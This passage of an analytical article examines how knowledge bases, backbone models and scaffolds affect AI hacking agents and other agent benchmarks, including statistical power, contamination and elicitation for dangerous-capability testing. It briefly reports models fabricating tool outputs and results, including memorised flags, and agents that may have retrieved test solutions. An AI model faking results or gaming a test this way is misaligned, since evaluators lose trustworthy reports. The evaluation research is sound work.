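| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
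| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that knowledge bases often do harm, because three of the six scaffolds improved significantly without one. They name Cruiser and LuaN1aoAgent, and the third must be CyberStrikeAI, which gained 6 points. But they call the same gain limited when XBow-Competition gets it from using its knowledge base. The scoring also makes some differences look larger than they are. For example, LuaN1aoAgent gained 7 points by finding two more flags, one hard and one easy.

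Two passes are too few to detect differences this small. If the within-task variance was 0.11, as it was for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two totals, each from 44 runs, has a standard error of about 3 flags. For five of the six scaffolds, the total changed by two flags or fewer. A change as large as Cruiser's seven flags would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, and about 14% of the time in at least one of six comparisons.

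The five scaffolds other than Cruiser captured a combined 137 flags in 220 runs with their knowledge bases and 137 without. Under the same assumption about noise, the 95% interval for their average change is about ±6 percentage points, which rules out a large average benefit or harm for these challenges and this model. Individual knowledge bases may still have helped on some challenges, with losses on others offsetting the gains.

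For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on one scaffold, the researchers would have needed about 8 passes with the knowledge base and 8 without. A 5-point effect would have taken 32 of each. Some ablations of hacking agents use larger samples. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports 70 attempts with each version of an agent, although none of the components it removed was a knowledge base. Successes fell from 59 to 50 without a module that corrects faulty commands, but that difference is only about 1.8 standard errors if the attempts were independent.

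### What the agents did with their documents

Peng and colleagues found from the logs that most of these agents rarely searched their knowledge bases. LuaN1aoAgent completed a search in only 22 of its 44 runs, and in most of those it searched once. Cruiser completed a search in 9 runs. A knowledge base can hardly affect the results of an agent that doesn't search it, so most of the small differences in the table are probably noise.

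A plausible explanation for Cruiser's improvement is that the agent had relied so heavily on the example passwords in its knowledge base that it got stuck at simple login pages. Without the examples, it tried other passwords and found the right ones. Six of the seven extra flags were on easy challenges, which fits this explanation. But if the agent saw the examples only in the nine runs with a completed search, they could explain the whole difference only if they caused at least seven of those runs to fail. The evaluator could check this by listing the failed runs in which the agent had read the examples.

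Other logs show different failures:

- On one easy challenge, two agents retrieved advice about forging login tokens, which had nothing to do with the solution. CTFSOLVER abandoned the idea quickly and captured the flag, while XBow-Competition spent a considerable time on it.
- On one hard challenge, an agent retrieved documents about the right kind of weakness, but they didn't cover the unusual variant it needed. The agent gradually concluded that the target had some other weakness.
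- On another easy challenge, XBow-Competition retrieved two kinds of advice in consecutive steps. It tried one, failed, and never returned to the other.

These cases show how retrieval can mislead an agent, but not how much it lowers the success rate. An agent without documents can also waste time on a wrong idea, and nobody knows how the same run would have gone without the retrieved text. Comparing runs that included a search with runs that didn't would be misleading, because agents may search mostly when they are already stuck.

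### Documents that match the target

One challenge depended on a known vulnerability in Apache, a widely used web server. CTFSOLVER's knowledge base contained a tested program for exploiting that vulnerability. The scaffold runs its stored programs against every page it finds, so their use doesn't depend on the model starting a search. CTFSOLVER captured the flag in both runs with the knowledge base and in neither run without it, which accounts for the 4 points it lost. The other 14 agents in the main comparison captured this flag in 6 of 28 runs.

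Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, found a similar benefit on a larger scale. They tested five scaffolds with Gemini 3 Pro on 50 web applications with known vulnerabilities. Their knowledge base supplied verified exploit templates. Each agent first had to identify the vulnerability and then exploit it. If an agent failed to identify it, the researchers supplied the correct identifier before the second part, so that the mistake couldn't affect the exploitation result.

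The knowledge base raised the number of exploited targets for all five scaffolds, by 4 to 12 out of 50, and the combined total rose from 142 to 188 out of 250. Even if each agent attempted each target only once, a gain of 46 is far too large to be chance. One scaffold, CyberStrikeAI, exploited 40 targets with this knowledge base and 29 without it. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the same scaffold did slightly better without its own knowledge base. The two experiments used different backbone models, but they also differed in how closely the documents matched the tasks. Peng and colleagues used XBOW's challenges, which are mostly original puzzles, whereas Yu and colleagues used published vulnerabilities and templates for exploiting them.

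Their result therefore shows that agents can use the right material, not that an ordinary library would contain it. Their abstract also exaggerates the gap between exploiting vulnerabilities and finding them. It compares the 90% exploitation rate that the best agent achieved with the knowledge base to the identification rate of about 50% that is typical of agents without it. With the knowledge base, the best agent scored 90% on both.

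An older, much-cited experiment gave the agent the right text directly. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their public descriptions and one (7%) without the descriptions. Both figures are pass@5. With descriptions, individual runs succeeded only 40% of the time on average.

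The drop from 13 to 1 is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the value of a knowledge base. The descriptions told the agent which weakness to look for, so removing them also made the task harder. The researchers had also already chosen the right document, so the agent didn't have to search for it. Without descriptions, the agent identified the correct vulnerability on 5 of the 15 targets in at least one of its five attempts, but exploited only one of those targets. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped the agent exploit weaknesses as well as find them.

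Matching documents can also make a test too easy. *VulnBot* reports that its agent took over a practice machine called WestWild from start to finish after the developers added retrieval. *xOffense* (2025), whose agent uses the same two document sources, also reports complete success on WestWild with retrieval. Since HackingArticles publishes walkthroughs of practice machines, the agents may have retrieved the solution to the test. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving walkthroughs and benchmark solutions out of their knowledge base.

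### Telling the explanations apart

When removing a knowledge base makes no difference, or even raises the score, an evaluator can use further tests to find out why.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The store contains nothing useful | Have an expert search it for each task | The expert finds no relevant passage |
| The search returns the wrong passages | Give the agent the passages that the expert found | Success rises |
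| The agent doesn't use the text | Read the retrieval logs and the actions that follow | The right passage arrives, but the agent's actions don't change |
| The text takes up too much space | Replace it with irrelevant text of equal length | The agent does as badly with the irrelevant text |
| The model already knows the content | Add tasks newer than its training data | Correct passages help on the new tasks but not on the old ones |
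| The result is chance | Repeat both versions more often | The difference shrinks or changes direction |

Giving the agent the correct passages by hand is often the most informative first test, because it bypasses both the search and the agent's decision whether to search. If success rises, better retrieval is worth the effort. If it doesn't, improving the search engine won't help. The model may be unable to apply the text, or it may not need it.

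*xOffense* provides an example of missing skill. It tested the same knowledge base with two versions of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary one and one with extra training in penetration testing. On WestWild, the specially trained version completed every step, while the ordinary one scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The specially trained version also gained more from retrieval overall. Removing the knowledge base only from the ordinary model would have understated the documents' value.

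Irrelevant text of the same length serves as a dummy component in place of the retrieved passages. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of runs both with and without its documents, but in only 42% with the irrelevant text. The extra length then lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points and the content raises it by 8, so shorter passages might produce a real improvement. The irrelevant text should appear at the same points in the run as the real passages. It should also be clearly unrelated to hacking, since plausible advice about the wrong target could mislead the agent and lower its score for reasons other than length.

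Peng and colleagues only compared agents with and without their knowledge bases, so they had to use the logs to choose between these explanations. For the agents that hardly ever searched, the next step would be to insert relevant passages automatically and see whether the results change.

Retrieval is also less useful when the model's training already covered the content. Deng and colleagues argue that stores of tool documentation mostly filled gaps in older models and help less as models improve. As evidence, they report that the spread in XBOW scores among five hacking agents narrowed from 12 points with GPT-4o (27% to 39%) to 9 points with GPT-5 (40% to 49%). This comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval because the agents differed in many other ways, and the highest score with GPT-5 came from an agent that uses retrieval.

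A model with good general knowledge may still get exact details wrong. *Aria* (2025) describes an agent that translates mathematical statements into code for the proof-checking program Lean, which requires the exact names of definitions in Lean's library. Without retrieval, the agent's accuracy fell from 69% to 61% on one set of problems and from 42.9% to 0% on a harder set, where the model referred to definitions that didn't exist. Testing only the easier set would have greatly understated how much the agent depended on retrieval.

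### What the model still remembers

An agent without a knowledge base still has the knowledge in its backbone model. On the Apache challenge, agents named the correct vulnerability in 25 of 30 runs, usually in the model's first response after receiving the server's version number. Two of these agents were baselines that Peng and colleagues built from general coding agents with a terminal, a short prompt and no knowledge base. Each captured the flag in one of its two runs. An agent's score without a knowledge base therefore doesn't measure its reasoning alone, because the agent may have recalled the answer.

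It is legitimate for a model to recall general facts about software, as human experts often do. The score becomes misleading when the model has seen the test's solutions during training, a problem called *contamination*, because it can then repeat a solution that it couldn't have worked out. Peng and colleagues cite an extreme case from a study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InterCode-CTF, an older set of hacking tasks. In 38.4% of runs, the model made up the target's replies instead of waiting for real ones, and the made-up replies sometimes included flags it had memorised.

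A model can also know many facts about hacking and still fail at most hacking tasks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 87.8% of multiple-choice questions about capture-the-flag exercises but solved only 19.5% of actual tasks, or 36.5% with retrieval. The survey concludes that the main difficulty is applying knowledge, not storing it. But recognising a correct answer in a list is easier than recalling it unaided, and the gain from retrieval suggests that the model also lacked some of the details it needed.

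Telling a model to ignore what it remembers is an unreliable control. *CTFusion* (2026) describes an experiment on NYU CTF Bench, a set of past competition tasks, in which researchers told an agent not to use prior knowledge of each task. Across two backbone models, the number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute much of the lost success to contamination. But the model may be unable to follow the instruction, or may apply it too broadly and avoid useful general knowledge as well. The drop is also only about 1.6 standard errors if the 360 attempts were independent.

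Tasks that the model can't have seen are safer. XBOW commissioned original challenges and kept them secret until it released them. The files also contain a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. After publication, the protection depends on developers doing this. Fang and colleagues instead checked which of their 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended. Eleven did, and the agent exploited 9 of those when given descriptions, so it can't have memorised most of its successes.

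Deng and colleagues entered their agent in a live competition on Hack The Box, a training platform, where the solutions to 13 new machines stayed secret until the season ended. The agent gained control of 10 machines, including all eight easy and medium ones, and it can't have copied the solutions from published walkthroughs. However, it had its knowledge base throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

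An evaluator could combine both tests by running the agent with and without its knowledge base on old and new tasks. Suppose the documents add 2 points on old tasks and 15 on new ones. If the documents cover both groups equally well, the 13-point difference would suggest that the model already knew much of what they say about the old tasks. With 22 tasks in each group and a within-task variance of 0.11, the evaluator would need to run each version about ten times on every task to detect that difference 80% of the time.

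## What replacing the language model shows

An evaluator can also replace an agent's backbone model and keep the scaffold the same. Developers do this to choose a model, and safety researchers do it to compare how much different models could help an attacker. Each score reflects both the model's ability and its fit with the scaffold, because a prompt, tool format or stopping rule that suits one model may suit another badly. The scores therefore don't rank the models by ability alone, though readers often treat them as if they do.

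### Equal settings and best settings

To compare models in one scaffold, the evaluator gives each the same tools, amount of conversation history, budget and number of retries after a provider error. Settings like these are easy to leave unequal by mistake, as temperature and history were in Erdem's trial. The evaluator also has to decide what an equal budget means, because an equal step limit favours a model that does a lot in each step, an equal token limit favours one that writes little, and an equal spending limit favours a cheap one.

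Identical settings can still put one model at a disadvantage. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 with nano-agent led DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent by 43 points when both ran at temperature 0, but by 32 points when each ran at the temperature its developers suggest.

Both figures are correct answers to different questions. A team that can't change its scaffold or settings wants to know the effect of changing only the model. A company that can adapt everything to the model it buys wants to compare each model at its best, and so does a researcher worried about a determined attacker. For that comparison, as in an ablation, the evaluator has to tune each version the same amount.

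### Five models in two hacking scaffolds

Peng and colleagues combined each of five models with two of their hacking scaffolds, XBow-Competition and CTFSOLVER, to make ten agents. They ran each agent twice, using the same 22 challenges and 130-point scoring as in the knowledge-base tests.

| Backbone model | XBow-Competition: score | XBow-Competition: flags in 44 runs | CTFSOLVER: score | CTFSOLVER: flags in 44 runs |
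|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 37 | 106 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 35 | 84 | 34 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, chat version | 77 | 30 | 88 | 34 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, reasoning version | 68 | 28 | 91 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 22 | 74 | 29 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first and GPT-5.2 last in both scaffolds, but the order of the three models in between was reversed from one scaffold to the other. Replacing the chat version of DeepSeek with Gemini raised the score by 17 points in XBow-Competition and lowered it by 4 points in CTFSOLVER. Peng and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent and place Gemini second, but Gemini came second only in XBow-Competition.

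With the same within-task variance of 0.11, the difference between two of these flag counts has a standard error of about 3 flags. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is 15 flags in one scaffold and 9 in the other, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal among the three middle models is much less certain. In CTFSOLVER they are within one flag of each other, and Gemini has the lowest score of the three only because it captured no flags on the hard challenges, which earn the most points.

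GPT-5.2's last place is surprising because the model ranks high on general coding benchmarks. The logs suggest that part of the problem was a poor fit between the model and the scaffold. XBow-Competition ends a run whenever the model's turn contains no tool call. On some challenges, GPT-5.2 stopped exploring after about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds and wrote a summary, which ended the run. Another scaffold might have told it to continue. The model also invented results on several challenges, so the stopping rule can't explain all its failures. Rerunning GPT-5.2 with a different stopping rule would show how many it explains.

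*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a coding study, found a similar mismatch and traced it more precisely. It compared three scaffolds with the same models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Every scaffold limits the length of a single response. When a response hit that limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, which happened in 52 runs. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its runs ended there, 33 of them in failure. This difference would have had little effect on a model that writes shorter responses.

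The choice of model can also determine whether a component has any effect. XBow-Competition lets the model hand part of a task to a second agent that starts with an empty context window. Of the five models, only Opus 4.6 used this option. On one hard challenge, it delegated the main part of the attack, and the second agent succeeded without the earlier attempts in its context. An ablation with any of the other four models would have shown no benefit from this component.

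### Coding agents with a short prompt

In the main comparison, with the chat version of DeepSeek as the backbone model, the two baselines that Peng and colleagues built from the coding agents Kimi CLI and Claude Code scored 72 and 69. Several scaffolds built specifically for hacking scored much lower, including CyberStrikeAI with 55 and Cruiser with 42.

Two of the specialised scaffolds are built on coding agents that also served as baselines. XBow-Competition, based on Kimi CLI, scored 77, five points more than the Kimi baseline, and a single flag on a hard challenge is worth that much. Tinyctfer, based on Claude Code, scored less than the Claude Code baseline. It made the model write a Python script for every test instead of sending a request directly, and it sometimes recorded only that an attempt had been blocked, without the explanation in the target's reply. The baseline agent received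 the whole reply and could adjust.

Such baselines let readers compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the scaffold. Replacing DeepSeek with Opus 4.6 inside XBow-Competition added 22 points, far more than XBow-Competition had added over the plain coding agent. The model seems to have mattered more than that scaffold's special features. However, the researchers tested the other four models only in the two specialised scaffolds, so it is not known whether Opus 4.6 would have needed those features.

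Peng and colleagues conclude that coding agents do well on easy challenges but reach a ceiling on hard ones. The evidence for a ceiling is weak, because each baseline captured one flag in eight runs on the hard challenges, while the best specialised scaffold with the same model captured three.

### A larger model in three scaffolds

Two passes are too few to measure reliably how much a new model's benefit depends on the scaffold. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made enough runs to measure this on their flight-delay task. In their third study, they replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in three scaffolds and ran each new agent 52 times. The table leaves out runs that broke the data rules or delivered a program that didn't work (6 of 156 for the smaller model and 12 of 156 for the larger one).

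| Scaffold | Mean AUC, GLM-5.3 Flash | Mean AUC, GLM-5.3 | Gain (95% interval) | Chance that one run of each favours the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 (0.0110 to 0.0193) | 15% |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 (0.0021 to 0.0113) | 33% |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 (0.0016 to 0.0094) | 35% |
| All three | 0.7380 | 0.7471 | 0.0091 (0.0066 to 0.0115) | 28% |

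The average gain of 0.0091 is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so the larger model is almost certainly better on this task. But the gain is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between runs of a single agent, so a team that tried each model once would pick the wrong one 28% of the time. Detecting a gain of this size takes about 21 runs of each model.

Switching to the larger model raised pi's average more than twice as much as it raised the other scaffolds' averages. Pi's gain exceeded Hermes's by 2.7 standard errors and OpenCode's by 3.3, and both differences remain significant after Holm's correction. Pi had the lowest average with the smaller model and the highest with the larger one, so a team that chose its scaffold using the smaller model and upgraded the model later would have passed over the scaffold that did best with the larger model.

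The results call for caution because the researchers had planned to compare the two models, but not the gains of particular scaffolds. They also ran the models a day apart through a hosted service that could have changed in between. A change in the service is an unlikely explanation, though, because the larger model's gain was 0.0075 in a smaller, earlier study where runs of the two models overlapped in time.

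On flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.0027. It was still 3.8 standard errors from zero, but detecting it would take about 82 runs of each model. Pi's extra gain over OpenCode fell to 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. Much of the larger model's advantage was therefore specific to the year the agents had used to tune their programs.

The comparison also depends on what the evaluator keeps equal, because the larger model, GLM-5.3, scores higher than GLM-5.3 Flash with the same number of runs but lower with the same budget. At list prices, one run cost about $9.50 with GLM-5.3 and $0.62 with Flash. A single GLM-5.3 run produced a median AUC of 0.7482. Keeping the best of five Flash runs produced a median between 0.7493 and 0.7518, depending on the scaffold, for about $3.

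### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest recent example of a scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. An agent receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

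The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations, a step called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
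|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. At maximum effort in both scaffolds, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The effect of reasoning effort also depended strongly on the scaffold. Raising effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard scaffold and about 2 points with the adapter. Someone who tested only one scaffold would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how much effort matters.

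Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see a record of its recent moves, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

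OpenAI made this measurement itself and had a stake in the result. ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support the same conclusion and are better evidence, because ARC Prize organises the benchmark.

Comparing models that ran on different scaffolds can badly distort the difference between them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. That 55-point improvement is still very large, but the popular comparison added another 37 points that came from the change in scaffold and effort.

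### Success and cost

Other experiments have found that the scaffold changes the cost of a task much more than the chance of success. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's summary reports this result for *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combined seven models with three scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex CLI and pi). The experiment used samples of 30 tasks from two benchmarks and averaged three attempts per task. The best agent succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on one sample, so a better scaffold could hardly raise its success rate there.

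*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that, with each of two models, token cost differed 40-fold between scaffolds but success rate differed by at most 8 points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the most expensive scaffold cost anywhere from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much, depending on the model. *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports on the same experiment. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same agent again.

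Two papers dispute that the scaffold's effect on success is small. *How good is your harness?* analysed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and concluded that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often influences results more than the model does.

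These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the size of either effect depends on which models, scaffolds and tasks the experiment includes. Three mature coding scaffolds will differ little on short repairs, and so will three leading models. A scaffold that deletes the agent's memory will make a large difference in a game that takes hundreds of moves. Choosing the best of many scaffolds after seeing their scores also exaggerates the gain, since the winner was probably lucky. A general claim that the model or the scaffold matters more is therefore of little use to someone with a particular task.

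### What a failure leaves open

A single success, with no cheating in the logs, shows that a combination of model and scaffold can do a task, but not how often it will. A failure shows only that the combination didn't succeed within that budget and number of tries. A model's score in any one scaffold is therefore a lower bound on what the model can achieve, apart from chance variation. Astra's 62.7% was a correct measurement with the Standard scaffold, but it would have seriously underestimated what the model could do in those games.

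GPT-5.2's results on two of the hard hacking challenges illustrate the same point on a smaller scale. With XBow-Competition, it captured the flag on one challenge in both runs and failed on the other in both. With CTFSOLVER, the results were reversed. Two runs are too few to say that either scaffold suits either challenge, but the model can evidently contribute to solving both. An evaluator with only one scaffold would have recorded one of the challenges as something the model could not solve.

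*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It can include better prompts and tools, a larger budget, different settings, more attempts, a new scaffold or further training. OpenAI's two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol are a simple case, since the model didn't change. Elicitation matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may have years to improve the model's performance, while the evaluator has only a few weeks.

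A scaffold can go beyond elicitation. If it contains the plan of attack for a particular target, the person who wrote the plan deserves part of the credit for a success. Extra tools raise a milder version of this problem. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own programs, and advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Combined performance is usually the right measure of danger, as long as an attacker could get the same tools.

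More runs in one scaffold can't rule out that the scaffold suits the model poorly. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out an attack. If it can, any given scaffold has a 60% chance of suiting it, and it succeeds in 30% of runs in a suitable scaffold and none in an unsuitable one. After ten failures in one scaffold, the probability that the model is capable falls from 50% to 29%. Another twenty failures in the same scaffold leave it at 29%, because if the model is capable, the scaffold almost certainly doesn't suit it. Ten failures in each of three scaffolds would reduce the probability to 7%.

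The numbers are invented, and real scaffolds often share the same faults, so testing in a second or third one adds less information than this calculation assumes. Even so, ranking models or claiming that a model lacks an ability requires tests in more than one scaffold.

Repeated failure is reasonable evidence of inability once the evaluator has looked for other explanations and found none. The logs should show that the model interpreted the task correctly, could use its tools and didn't stop because of a refusal, a length limit or a provider error. Raising the budget should also no longer improve the results. If an agent still completes more steps each time the evaluator doubles its budget, its failure at the current limit is weak evidence that it would fail at a higher one. The evidence of inability is stronger if another model succeeds in the same scaffold, which proves that the task is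 possible there, and if the failing model can solve easier tasks of the same kind.

The evaluator can then use hints to find where the agent has difficulty. They might tell the agent which weakness the target has, or start the run halfway through the attack. If the agent still fails from there, poor planning at the start doesn't fully explain the failure. Even then, the evaluator should conclude only that the model failed under the elicitation they tried. The report should describe that elicitation in enough detail for someone else to try something different.

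### Whether a common scaffold is the only fair comparison

Some researchers would object that if every company may choose its own scaffold, the company with the most engineers may win, and nobody can tell whether its model is better. ARC Prize defends its Standard scaffold partly because it tests every provider's model under the same conditions. It also believes that a future system with general human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games with that minimal scaffold.

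This is a good reason to include a common scaffold, but a weaker reason to use only one, because identical conditions don't affect all models equally. Discarding private reasoning does the most harm to models trained to rely on it, while ending the run when a turn contains no tool call does the most harm to those that tend to stop and summarise.

Two evaluators who each test all their models in the same scaffold can still get opposite rankings if one uses a different scaffold from the other. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested several models on 26 tasks involving images and other media. With Claude Code, Kimi-K3 scored 60.9 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 52.9. With Codex, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 71.2 and Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 and fully solved none of the tasks. With so few tasks, the 8-point lead in Claude Code could be chance, but the 43-point gap in Codex is harder to attribute to chance. A score that drops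 this much in one scaffold may come from a technical fault in the connection between the model and the scaffold, like the malformed tool arguments that Podivilov and colleagues traced to OpenRouter. An evaluator who had used only Codex might not have suspected such a fault.

A model does not necessarily perform best in its developer's own scaffold. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 coding tasks, each in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. Compared with the neutral scaffold, the developer's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower for Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher for GPT-5.5. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from a 10-point loss to a 7.5-point gain, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. With Opus 4.8, the developer's scaffold did worse on repairs to existing software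 and better on contest problems, but Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data.

An evaluator with enough money can run every model in several scaffolds, including a minimal one and each developer's own, and publish the score of every combination. Even five models in three scaffolds, with five runs on each of 20 targets, require 1,500 runs. ARC Prize has adopted a cheaper compromise for its leaderboard, where it will report clearly labeled results for both the common scaffold and the provider's.
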